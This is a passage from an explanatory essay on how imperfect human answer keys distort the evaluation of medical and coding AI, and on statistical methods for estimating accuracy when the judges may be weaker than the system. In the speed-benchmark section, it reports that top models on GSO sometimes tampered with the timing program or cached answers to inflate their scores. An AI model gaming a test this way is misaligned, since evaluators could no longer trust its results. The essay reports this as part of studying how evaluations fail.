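The Sepsis-3 label that Wong and colleagues used partly records doctors' decisions rather than patient outcomes, because a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if a doctor orders a culture and the patient receives antibiotics. The label can also place the onset of sepsis later than the point at which clinicians would start treatment. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* gave 153 clinicians descriptions based on eight real cases and asked when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. An alert two hours before that onset would count as early, but by then these clinicians would, on average,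 have been treating the patient for five hours.

### High scores and what hospitals found

*Is AI Ground Truth Really 'True'?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) is a field study of how managers at a major US hospital evaluated five machine-learning tools. Each tool had high reported accuracy, measured against labels from qualified experts. None met expectations when the hospital tried them in practice.

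Lebovitz and colleagues explain this by distinguishing "know-what" from "know-how". The labels record only know-what, the answer an expert gave, and omit know-how, the practices experts use to deal with uncertainty before they commit to an answer. A radiologist who is unsure about a shadow might compare it with last year's scan or phone the referring doctor. A test set that contains only the image and the final answer can't show whether a tool can handle such a case.

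The study shows that the managers who had to decide whether to buy the tools found the reported accuracy a poor guide. Once they understood how uncertain the labels were, they could better judge each tool's risks and benefits. The study doesn't prove that the tools were less accurate than the hospital's doctors, because it followed only one hospital and the tools were judged partly against the managers' expectations.

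Microsoft's MAI-DxO was scored against known final diagnoses, which avoids some of these problems because a system could be right even if most doctors would have been wrong. HealthBench, by contrast, scores advice on criteria that physicians wrote. MAI-DxO simulates a panel of clinical experts and works through a complex case step by step. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports that it was more than twice as accurate as general physicians.

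A known diagnosis makes the answer key more reliable, but the meaning of the comparison still depends on which doctors are chosen. General physicians would often refer a complex case to a specialist, so they are a weak comparison group for such cases. Doctors at work can also look things up and ask colleagues, and a test that prevents this will underestimate them. Difficult cases with a known diagnosis also cannot show how often the system would raise a false alarm about an ordinary patient with a headache.

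### What can go wrong with outcome labels

A patient's later outcome doesn't always reflect their condition at the time of the test. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. Radiologists who re-examined the mammograms found no visible sign of cancer in 82 of the women (69%). Some of those tumours may have been too small to see, and others may not have existed yet. The AI's sensitivity of 54% in the British study therefore doesn't mean that it missed 46% of the detectable cancers. Comparing the AI's sensitivity with the first reader's is more reliable than using either figure alone, because both were tested on the same undetectable cancers.

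Treatment causes a more serious problem because it changes the outcome. Suppose 200 patients are equally ill, each with a 30% risk of dying without treatment. Doctors recognise the illness in half of them and give those patients a treatment that cuts the risk to 10%. About 10 of the treated patients die, and about 30 of the others. A system that gives all 200 the same high risk is right about how ill they are, but a system that gives a lower risk to the patients whose illness doctors recognise will predict the deaths better. If a hospital used the second system to decide who needed treatment, it might stop treating the patients whom treatment had been saving.

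Wulczyn and colleagues reduced this problem by studying patients after surgery, because treatment varies much more among patients who have had only a biopsy. They also compared the system with the pathologists separately in patients with and without known further treatment. The system's C-index was higher by 0.08 among the 1,327 patients without known further treatment and by 0.09 among the 190 with it, though the second group was too small for a firm conclusion. These comparisons could account only for treatment that the hospital knew about.

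Many patients have no outcome label because they never had a confirming test. If a radiologist sees nothing and an AI system suspects cancer, routine care won't produce a biopsy. Researchers must then leave the patient out or wait to see whether a cancer appears. Leaving these patients out removes many of the disagreements that Glasziou and colleagues consider most informative. In the two-by-two example, the 27 sick patients found only by the new test are the least likely to get a confirming test.

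Waiting for outcomes also leaves gaps in the data, because some people don't come back. Kelly and colleagues excluded women who had neither a cancer diagnosis nor a later screening, and they acknowledge that this may have removed women from underserved groups who couldn't attend regularly. *TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating clinical AI, warns that if doctors underdiagnose a disease in some group of patients, a system that repeats their bias can look accurate. The surest remedy is to do further tests on some patients whom doctors would normally send home. ScreenTrustMRI did this by giving MRI scans to women with negative mammograms.

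Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Finding one is called overdiagnosis, and it exposes the patient to treatment that has no benefit. An evaluation that counts every biopsy-confirmed cancer as a success rewards a system for overdiagnosis, even when the biopsies are correct.

The MASAI results show how hard it is to rule out. Sensitivity in such a trial is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

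sensitivity with AI = 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5%

Even if AI support had prevented no interval cancers, leaving their rate at 1.76, the extra cancers found at screening would have raised sensitivity from about 74% to 78%, which is roughly two thirds of the improvement.

Radiologists with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Both figures are uncertain, but interval cancers should have fallen much more if all the extra cancers had been about to cause symptoms. The other extra cancers may be ones that the next screening would have caught anyway, or ones that would never have caused harm.

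*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, takes the more favourable view that the extra cancers are a sign of real benefit, because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is some evidence of benefit, since invasive tumours are more dangerous than those still confined to the milk ducts, but a harmless tumour would also be small and would not have spread. The interval cancers are somewhat better evidence, because the group with AI had fewer large ones (38 compared with 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 compared with 59). However, Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive, and the counts are too small to establish whether the benefit is real.

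Deaths from breast cancer would be a better outcome to measure, but they take many years to accumulate and are rare enough to require enormous trials. In November 2026, England began a trial that is due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will assess whether AI tools can improve early detection. Overdiagnosis would also increase early detection, so researchers will need to follow these women well beyond the three years to distinguish it from a real improvement.

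## Software: the human solution as the answer key

A screening trial can take years to show whether an AI system's extra findings were real. Evaluators of coding systems can get an answer much sooner by running the code. The result is an outcome label, so they could in principle do without expert opinion, but many of them use tests that a developer wrote for one particular human solution.

### From matching text to running tests

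Early researchers in AI code generation mostly scored a program by comparing its text with a reference solution. Some required an exact match, while others used looser measures such as BLEU, which comes from machine translation and counts the short word sequences that two texts share. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021), the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex model, objected that a huge number of different programs can do the same job. For example, if the reference solution adds up a list of prices with `sum(prices)`, a three-line loop that adds them one at a time is also correct but shares little of the text, while `max(prices)` differs by only one word but returns the highest price instead of the total.

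Chen and colleagues instead ran the code on unit tests, which call a piece of code with a known input and check the output. They wrote 164 programming problems by hand, with an average of 7.7 tests each, and Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each. They also calculated BLEU scores for Codex's programs and found that wrong programs often scored higher than right ones.

If the tests check only what the problem description asks for, any correct program passes, however much it differs from the author's. This is easy to ensure for a short exercise with tests written for the purpose, but harder when the tests come from real software projects.

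### How SWE-bench works

SWE-bench, first released in 2023, tests AI systems on changes that developers made to 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains the procedure, which goes as follows:

1. The benchmark's builders choose an issue from GitHub, a website where developers share and discuss code. An issue is a bug report or a request for a feature, and the builders choose only issues that a developer has already resolved.
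2. They take the pull request that resolved it, which is the set of changes the developer proposed to the project. It contains both the gold patch and tests for it.
3. They find the tests that fail before the gold patch and pass after it. These show whether a patch resolves the issue. Other tests pass both before and after, and show whether a patch has broken something else.
4. The AI system receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix. It sees neither the tests nor the gold patch.
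5. The system edits the code, and gets credit only if every test in both groups passes.

The system's code is graded by tests, not by comparing its text with the gold patch. These tests come from the same pull request as the gold patch, and a developer who writes tests for one change may check details that other correct solutions lack. In one task, a user reported that a setting called `copy` had no effect. The project's developers decided to retire the setting. Their test requires a warning in the exact words they agreed on in a discussion the system can't access, so a system that made the setting work instead would fail.

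OpenAI asked 93 software developers to check 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers per task. They flagged 61.1% of these tasks because the tests might reject valid solutions. One developer's objection was enough to flag a task, so the true share is probably lower. OpenAI and the benchmark's creators selected 500 of the tasks that passed this check for SWE-bench Verified, which became the standard measure of progress in AI coding.

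### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Eighteen months later, OpenAI looked again at the tasks that models kept failing. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and a further team checked any fault they reported. They found material faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

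| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests require implementation details that the issue doesn't mention | 35.5% |
| Tests check extra features that the issue doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

A task from pylint, a tool for checking Python code, illustrates the first fault. Pylint includes a program called pyreverse that draws diagrams of other programs. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, which are programmers' notes on what kind of data a variable holds. The user wanted the diagram to show `a : String` for a variable marked as text.

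The developer who fixed this wrote a new helper function named `get_annotation`, and the test file begins by importing it. Suppose an AI system puts the same logic into an existing function, or names its helper `read_type_hint`. Pyreverse now draws the diagram the user asked for, but importing `get_annotation` fails, so none of the tests in the file run. The system gets no credit for the task because it didn't choose the same name as the developer.

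The second fault arises when one pull request resolves several issues. In a task from sympy, a mathematics library, the developer fixed three problems in one function, but the task description covers only the last. Models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones its model had trouble with. About 82 of them were faulty, so at least about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are. The true share may be higher, because auditing only failures can't reveal tests that are too easy to pass.

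### Why remembering the gold patch raises the score

The 12 projects are public, and AI developers train their models on public code, so a model may have seen the gold patch. A model that remembers the patch can repeat it instead of working out a solution. This helps most with the faulty tasks, because the patch contains the function name or extra feature that the issue leaves out.

OpenAI first noticed signs of memorization when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new option called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't specify. GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced an option with that name. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the gold patch or the exact wording of the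 issue for some tasks, and Gemini did so given only a task's ID. The audit doesn't report how many points memory adds to a typical score, but OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark.

Scores have since risen further. Claude Opus 5 is first on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, which the company no longer updates because the benchmark is saturated. The model passed 97.0% of the tasks, or 485 of 500, so it must have passed at least 67 of the roughly 82 faulty ones. The score doesn't show whether it worked out the missing details from the surrounding code, guessed them, or remembered them.

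Unlike a copied expert mistake, a remembered gold patch usually works. But the system gets credit for matching arbitrary choices, such as a function's name, that don't affect whether the code is correct.

### SWE-Bench Pro and tests that are too weak

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, whose public part has 731 longer and more realistic tasks. Within eight months, the best pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July 2026 the company published a similar audit of SWE-Bench Pro, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. In one review, AI agents investigated each of these tasks and a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, five software engineers examined each task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

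Some of these tasks had the opposite fault to the pylint example, with tests that checked too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. Weak tests are probably easy to overlook because nothing visibly goes wrong when a bad patch passes.

The two kinds of fault can partly cancel out in an average score. If a system's true accuracy is a, a share s of its correct patches fail, and a share w of its incorrect patches pass, then

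pass rate = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)w

Suppose s is 20% and w is 10%. A system that is right on 90% of tasks passes 73%, and one that is right on 60% passes 52%. The better system still ranks first, but with a smaller lead, as it does when reference labels contain random errors. This holds only if s and w are the same for both systems. A system that has memorised the gold patches can reproduce the names and details the tests require, so its s may be close to zero. If its s were zero, it would pass 77.5% of tasks with a true accuracy of 75%, and would rank above the system that is right on 90%.

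### Patches that pass the tests but not the maintainers

Passing the tests is also a low bar in one respect, because the maintainers responsible for a real project review each patch before merging it into the official version, and they can reject code that passes. To test how much difference this review makes, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects for *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and 47 of the original human patches, and decided whether they would merge each one, without being told who or what had written it.

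The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, although their own projects had already merged all of them. The rejections were often over small matters, since the maintainers rated about 85% of these patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. Even so, if a benchmark relied on one maintainer's verdict, the human patches that serve as its answer key would score 68%.

METR allowed for this by dividing each model's merge rate by 0.68, so that a model whose patches the maintainers merged 34% of the time would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The adjustment is rough because it corrects for good patches that a maintainer rejects but not for bad ones that a maintainer accepts.

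The maintainers rejected many patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which the maintainers themselves decide. They rejected others for breaking unrelated code or failing to fix the issue, which are plain errors that the tests had missed.

The result doesn't mean AI systems couldn't write acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which much stronger models have since replaced. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally use, and might have recognised some of the human patches.

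METR's findings are compatible with OpenAI's, although they seem to conflict on one point. In METR's study, the maintainers looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. OpenAI found overly strict tests in more than a third of the tasks it audited. But OpenAI had selected tasks that a strong model kept failing, while METR's 31 patches were left over from a pilot and a later check. With a sample of only 27 issues, the true share with a valid patch could easily be as high as 19%. A patch can also fail an unfair test and still be wrong for another reason.

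### Copied bugs

Human code also contains bugs, and a model that learns from it can learn them too. Chen and colleagues (2021) found that when the code they gave Codex contained subtle bugs, the model continued it with worse code than it could otherwise write, even if the instructions asked for correct code. This gap grew with the size of the model. Codex had learned to continue text in the most likely way, and careless code is likely to be followed by more careless code. Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues found in *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (2023) that Codex reproduced known one-line bugs up to twice as often as the known correct versions.

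Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, repeated the experiment with seven models and 546 real bugs from Java projects. They gave each model the code leading up to the faulty line and asked it to continue. In one case, a programmer needed one variable for a shape called `p1` and another for a shape called `p2` but wrote `p1` both times, and GPT-3.5 made the same mistake.

GPT-4o's next line was identical to the corrected line in 151 cases and to the historical bug in 152. Of the GPT-4o lines that Guo and colleagues classified as buggy, 83% were exact copies of the original mistake, compared with 15% for the much smaller Gemma-7B. Guo and colleagues classified each line by comparing its text with the buggy and corrected lines, without running the code. They could therefore have misclassified a correct line written in a third way, so the exact copies are better evidence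 than the near matches.

These copies could come from memory, or the models could be making the same natural mistake as the programmer. Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*, tried to distinguish these explanations by checking whether each of 16,899 bugs and its fix appeared in a public code dataset used to train several small open models. For 67% of the pairs, neither version appeared. The models reproduced the bug more often than the fix whether or not either one was in the training data, so memory can't be the whole explanation. But they did so most often when the data contained only the bug, and including only the fix helped little.

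The models may have had information about which version was right that they didn't use. Al-Kaswan and colleagues compared the probability each model gave to the least likely piece of the buggy line with the probability it gave to the least likely piece of the fix. This comparison favoured the fix in 68–79% of pairs, even though the models more often wrote the bug. The result is only a hint, because some other ways of combining the probabilities favoured whichever version the model had seen.

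These experiments concern single lines written without running any code. Current coding agents run tests and revise their work, which should catch many such slips, but the experiments don't show how many remain. A slip matters for evaluation when the answer key contains it too. A benchmark that compares text with a faulty human solution rewards copying the bug. Tests can contain the same mistake. A programmer who confused `p1` with `p2` might run the faulty program and record its output as the expected result. A correct program would then fail the test.

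### Real flaws that count as false alarms

When the task is to find problems in code, the answer key is usually a list of problems that people found. In code review, the main example, a human reviewer reads a proposed change and comments on anything that looks wrong. A benchmark then scores an AI reviewer by how well its comments match the human ones. If the AI reports a real flaw that no person noticed, the benchmark counts it as a false alarm.

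In *AACR-Bench*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how incomplete human reviewers' lists of issues can be. They took 200 pull requests from 50 popular projects and extracted 391 issues from the human reviewers' comments. Then they had six AI models review the same changes, and 80 software engineers checked the results, at least two to a comment. This added 1,114 valid issues, for a total of 1,505. The human reviewers had found only 26% of them.

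Imagine two reviewers, one who reports exactly the 391 issues on the human list and one who reports all 1,505. Here are their precision (how many of their reports the list confirms) and recall (how much of the list they find):

| | Precision, human list | Recall, human list | Precision, full list | Recall, full list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the 391 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| Reports all 1,505 | 26% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

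Scored against the human list, the reviewer who found almost four times as many real problems seems to be wrong three times out of four. The full list is fairer, but it still contains only problems that people or those six models noticed. The study then tested five of the six, so the list may favour them over a system that finds different flaws.

Repeated expert review doesn't seem to produce a complete list of issues. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts went over the same 50 pull requests several times, and each pass found real issues that the last one had missed. The experts' list also lacked 41 concerns that had each been raised by at least three AI tools. AI tools also tend to look for different things than people do. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports that they comment much less often on design, documentation and ease of maintenance.

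One remedy is to stop treating every unmatched comment as wrong. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) sorts an AI reviewer's comments into three groups: "confirmed" comments match a human reviewer's concern, "plausible" ones are factually correct and reasonable but weren't raised by a human, and "fabricated" ones make false claims, such as describing a bug that doesn't exist. This works as long as the judge can tell plausible comments from fabricated ones, which is hardest for comments about subtle flaws, the kind a better reviewer would be valued for catching.

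*CodeReviewBench* instead counts a tool's suggestion as useful if the developer who opened the pull request changes the code in line with it. The benchmark covers more than 500,000 pull requests and 18 tools. Its precision rankings agreed fairly well with experts' assessments of the tools' comments (a correlation of 0.69 across 11 tools). Two of the authors work for companies that make such tools, though the data and code are open to inspection. The measure also counts a true warning as a false alarm if the developer ignores it for lack of time or because they don't understand it.

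Claims about security flaws are easier to settle, since a researcher can often prove a flaw is real by making the software misbehave. If an AI system reports a serious flaw in a widely used programming language, and the language's developers confirm and fix it, a benchmark based on the flaws known a month earlier would have counted the discovery as a false alarm.

### Measuring speed instead of similarity

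Evaluators can measure the results of some coding tasks on a scale that extends beyond what the human achieved. If the task is to make a program faster, they can time it with each patch to see whether the AI system's patch beats the human one.

Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-fficiency*, built a benchmark of this kind from 498 changes that developers made to speed up nine widely used Python libraries. The system receives the library's code and an example of a slow calculation. It has to make the calculation faster while the library's existing tests still pass. Its score on each task is

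speedup ratio = speedup from the system's patch / speedup from the gold patch

If the expert makes the calculation 5 times faster and the system makes it 1.2 times faster, the ratio of the system's speedup to the expert's is 0.24. If the system makes it 10 times faster, the ratio is 2. Ma and colleagues chose this measure partly because it rewards a system for surpassing the expert.

The design also avoids the problem in the pylint task. Ma and colleagues used only pull requests that left the tests unchanged, so nobody had written the tests to fit the gold patch. The human solution is a unit of measurement, and a system can reach a higher speed with a completely different method.

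The best model in the study, Claude 4.5 Opus, had an overall ratio of 0.225. This score is a harmonic mean, the number of tasks divided by the sum of 1/ratio, which gives great weight to the worst results, so it doesn't show how close the model came to the expert's speedup on a typical task. A system that doubled the expert's speedup on nine tasks and achieved a tenth of it on another would score 10 / (9 × 0.5 + 10), or 0.69, which is below the expert's 1.0. An evaluator who wants to know whether a system can beat experts should therefore also look at the ratios for individual tasks.

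Other speed benchmarks give no extra credit for beating the human solution. GSO, a set of 102 optimisation tasks, counts a task as solved if the system reaches at least 95% of the human speedup and its code still works correctly. The tasks come from improvements that programmers made to real software, according to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results. A patch that matches the programmer's gets the same credit as one that runs three times as fast. Raising the threshold above 100% would show how often a system beats the programmer.

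Evaluators can also measure memory use directly. *SWE-Opt* (2026) records both running time and peak memory. When three models worked as agents on its tasks, up to 94.1% of their patches were functionally correct, but the human solutions still ran considerably faster.

A high speed can also come from a trick. GSO found that top models sometimes interfered with the timing program or stored answers to avoid recomputing them. It now publishes an adjusted score, based partly on comparing the model's patch with the human one. This is a reasonable way to look for cheating, but an honest method that no programmer had thought of would also differ from the human patch, so a person needs to examine the difference. Ma and colleagues also found that models preferred small shortcuts suited to one input, while experts made deeper changes that were easier to maintain. Such a shortcut could beat the expert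 on the benchmark's example and do nothing for the library's other users.

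## Estimating accuracy when the judges may be weaker than the system

Many tasks have no objective check like timing a program or confirming a diagnosis with a biopsy. Evaluators have only experts' opinions to rely on, even when the system may be more accurate than the experts. Some statistical methods still try to estimate true accuracy by treating each opinion as fallible evidence and using the experts' agreement with one another to estimate how fallible it is.

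### Lehner's method on ten cases

Lehner (2015), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Automated Classification Systems Using Only Expert Ratings*, works through a small example. Four raters and a system each sort ten cases into four categories, A to D, and nobody knows the right answers. The last two columns of this table come from step 3 below:

| Case | The four raters | System | Most probable answer | Its probability |
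|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, D, C, C | A | C | 0.86 |
| 2 | B, D, C, C | C | C | 0.58 |
| 3 | C, C, D, C | C | C | 0.86 |
| 4 | B, B, D, D | B | B | 0.51 |
| 5 | A, B, B, B | B | B | 0.83 |
| 6 | C, B, D, A | A | A | 0.33 |
| 7 | A, A, A, A | A | A | 0.98 |
| 8 | A, D, B, C | C | A | 0.33 |
| 9 | D, B, A, A | D | A | 0.66 |
| 10 | A, D, A, B | B | A | 0.66 |

The method has four steps:

1. **Estimate the raters' accuracy.** Four raters form six pairs, so ten cases give 60 pairs of answers, of which 20 match. Two raters match if both are right or if both choose the same wrong answer. If each is right with probability p and there are k categories, then agreement = p² + (1 − p)²/(k − 1). With k = 4 and agreement of one third, p is 0.50.
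2. **Estimate how common each category is.** The raters chose A for 11 of their 40 answers, or 27.5%. Since they are right only half the time, and their mistakes are spread evenly, A must be the true answer in about 32.5% of cases. The figures for B, C and D are 25%, 25% and 17.5%.
3. **Work out the probability of each answer in each case, using Bayes' rule.** In case 1, three raters said C and one said D. If the truth is C, the probability of those answers is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1/6. Multiplying by the 25% base rate gives 0.0052. The same calculation gives 0.00025 for A, 0.00019 for B and 0.00041 for D, so C has 86% of the total.
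4. **Estimate the system's accuracy.** Put cases with similar top probabilities into groups. In each group, let g be the average top probability and m the share of cases where the system gave the most probable answer. The system's accuracy a then follows from m = ag + (1 − a)(1 − g)/(k − 1). In cases 1, 3 and 5, g is 0.85 and the system matched two of three, so a is 0.77. Any result below 0 or above 1 is set to that limit, and the average over all ten cases is 0.731.

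The raters are right on an estimated 50% of cases and the system on 73%. Kappa for these raters is 0.11. Evaluators usually want about 0.7 before they use ratings as labels, so they would normally have discarded this data.

Simply averaging the probabilities that step 3 gives to the system's answers yields 0.466. Lehner explains that this kind of average always underestimates the system's accuracy because it ignores the system's own answer as evidence, even though C becomes more likely when a good system answers C.

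Ten cases are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few for a real estimate. Only one of the five groups gave a result between 0% and 100%, and without the limits in step 4 the average would have been 127%.

### Where the estimate breaks down

Lehner tested the method in simulations where three raters chose among five categories. With 5,000 cases and raters who were right 60% of the time, the estimates clustered tightly around the system's true accuracy, even when that was 90%. With 200 cases, they were consistently within ten points of it. But with 50 cases and raters who were right 40% of the time, the estimates bore little relation to the system's true accuracy.

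These simulations assumed that all raters are equally good, all cases equally hard and all wrong answers equally likely. Lehner then dropped all three assumptions, making some raters better than others, some cases harder for everyone, and near misses more common than wild errors. Most of these changes make raters agree more often than their skill warrants. The method therefore estimated the raters' accuracy at 64% when it was 60%, and it underestimated systems that were much better than the raters. When raters were right 40% of the time, it estimated that a system with 90% accuracy was right only about 60% of the time.

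That bias is at least conservative, since it makes a strong system look weaker than it is. For five categories and three raters, Lehner recommends at least 200 cases if kappa is around 0.3 and 100 if it is around 0.55. He also warns against using the method on forecasts. Doctors predicting a patient's future reason from the same clues about something none of them can observe, whereas doctors making a diagnosis each observe signs of a disease the patient already has.

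In all these simulations, raters might find the same case hard, but they made their mistakes independently. No case had a feature that led every rater and the system to the same wrong answer.

### A certificate for beating the average human

Xu and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the average annotator's true accuracy and a lower bound on the system's, rather than estimating either one. If the system's lower bound is above the annotator's upper bound, the system is more accurate than the average annotator.

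The ceiling comes from how often the annotators agree:

average human accuracy ≤ √(average agreement between two annotators)

Two annotators agree whenever both are right, so their agreement rate is at least the probability that both are right. The proof assumes that one annotator being right doesn't make another less likely to be right. The probability that both are right is then at least the product of their accuracies, and averaging over all pairs gives a ceiling on the annotators' average accuracy, equal to the square root of their average agreement rate. A more rigorous version also counts each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves, which raises the ceiling when the panel is small.

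The system's rate of agreement with the panel's combined label is a lower bound on the system's accuracy only if the system corrects the panel's mistakes at least as often as it repeats them.

Xu and colleagues applied this to SNLI, a test with 10,000 pairs of sentences. Five annotators had judged whether the second sentence of each pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The ceiling for the average annotator was 87.9%, or 90.4% in the strict version. The best model, SemBERT, exceeded both ceilings, agreeing with the combined label on 91.9% of pairs.

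Both numbers come from a finite sample, so the certificate includes a confidence level. Let L be the system's agreement, H the human ceiling and N the number of cases. Allow a margin t for error in L and a margin u for error in H², chosen so that L − t = √(H² + u). Then

confidence = 1 − exp(−2Nt²) − exp(−2Nu²)

For SemBERT, setting u to 0.02 leaves about 0.029 for t, which gives a confidence of 99.97% with the lower ceiling. With the strict ceiling, the same formula gives at most about 71%. On a sentiment test with only 1,821 sentences, the best model beat the lower ceiling by a smaller margin, 3.2 points, and the confidence was 62%.

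The confidence level accounts only for sampling error. If the assumptions are false, a larger test set raises that level without making the certificate more reliable.

### What disagreement proves without assumptions

The human ceiling hardly needs its assumption. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, starts from the fact that two experts who give different answers to a question cannot both be right. If two experts disagree on 20 of 100 questions, they have made at least 20 mistakes between them, so their average accuracy is at most 90%. In general,

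average accuracy ≤ 1 − (disagreement rate / 2)

On SNLI, two annotators disagreed on about 23% of pairs. At most one of them can be right when they disagree, so their average accuracy can't exceed 88.6%. Taking the square root of their agreement rate gives 87.9%, only 0.7 percentage points lower.

Corrada-Emmanuel turns this idea into an alarm. An evaluator sets a minimum accuracy that every judge should reach, and a program searches for an answer key under which all of them could have reached that minimum. If no such key exists, at least one judge has fallen short, although the alarm can't identify which. He also proposes that any answer key built from disagreeing experts should be reported with the highest accuracy their disagreements allow.

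Agreement proves much less. Corrada-Emmanuel acknowledges that checking for logical consistency can never reveal when experts agree on a wrong answer, and the same is true when a system and a panel agree on one. Their disagreement rate limits how far apart their accuracies can be, but it doesn't show how accurate either is.

### What shared errors do to the certificate

The floor is therefore the certificate's weak point. System A from the 1,000-scan example, which misses the same 50 lesions as the panel, gets a floor of 97%, but its true accuracy is 95%.

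The error can also make a worse system look better. Suppose three readers produced those labels by majority vote, and each independently mislabeled about 11% of the scans without the unfamiliar lesion. The strict ceiling for the average reader would be 94%. System A would pass with 97%, while System B, which is right on every scan, would fail because it agrees with only 92% of the labels.

Lehner's method also ranks these two systems in the wrong order. If about half the patients are ill, it estimates System A's accuracy at nearly 100% and System B's at about 95%. This happens because all three readers agree on the 50 missed lesions, and the method treats a unanimous answer as almost certainly right.

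System A is better than these readers, so its certificate is correct at least on that point. But a certificate can also be wrong about that. Suppose 30 of every 100 scans are hard, and each expert reads those correctly 40% of the time and the other 70 correctly 90% of the time. The average expert is then right on 75 scans. A large panel's majority vote will be wrong on the 30 hard scans and right on the rest. A system that always gives the majority answer agrees with the panel on all 100 scans, and the ceiling for the average expert is 85%, so the system gets its certificate. But it is right on only 70 scans, five fewer than the average expert.

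Xu and colleagues' assumptions held when tested on two tasks with known answers, in which people had to find the most common colour or shape in a picture. When the human label for a shape was wrong, even the weaker of two image models was right 58% of the time. But those models had learned from computer-generated pictures, whereas the SNLI models had learned from human labels and could have picked up the annotators' mistakes. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of true labels to test the assumptions wherever possible.

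### Latent class models

Lehner's method and the certificate both treat annotators as a group. Latent class models estimate a separate error rate for each one. The true answer is the "latent class", a category that nobody observes directly. Dawid and Skene introduced a widely used version in 1979 to measure how often individual doctors make mistakes when the correct answers are unknown. It works by repetition:

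1. Start with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote.
2. Compare each doctor's answers with that guess to estimate how often the doctor makes each kind of mistake.
3. Work out the probability of each answer again, giving more weight to doctors who seem reliable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two imperfect tests can be enough to estimate the accuracy of both, if researchers give them to two groups of patients with different rates of disease. There are six unknowns: the sensitivity and specificity of each test, and the rate of disease in each group. Each group's two-by-two table gives three independent numbers, so the two tables together give the six needed to solve for the unknowns.

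The standard versions of these models assume conditional independence, meaning that once the true answer is fixed, one rater's answer gives no further information about another's. A faint tumour breaks this assumption, because if one doctor misses it, others probably will too. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, call the assumption "highly questionable" for most pairs of diagnostic tests.

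Later models allow some dependence between raters, but then the data may not be enough to determine how accurate the raters are. Suppose three doctors examine 1,000 patients and all agree on which 100 are ill. Perhaps they are always right, or perhaps 150 patients are ill and all three doctors miss the same 50. Both explanations fit the data perfectly. The FDA warns that different models can fit equally well and still produce very different estimates of accuracy, and it asks researchers to report results from a range of models.

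### Re-checking only the disagreements

Since the experts' labels may be wrong, it is natural to recheck the disputed cases. Researchers who test medical devices call this discrepant analysis, or discrepant resolution. They run a new test and an existing one on every patient, and use a third test to settle the cases where the first two disagree. Some then correct the existing test's results and use the corrected results to calculate the new test's accuracy.

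The FDA illustrates the problem with an example of 220 patients. The new test and the existing one agree on 211 of them, or 95.9%. A perfect third test on the other nine shows that the new test was right about eight. After the correction, the new test matches 219 of the 220 results. But the new and existing tests were both wrong about seven of the 211 patients, and nobody re-checked those because the tests agreed.

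| New test | After re-checking disagreements | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all results that are right | 99.5% | 96.4% |
| Sensitivity | 97.8% | 86.3% |
| Specificity | 100% | 99.4% |

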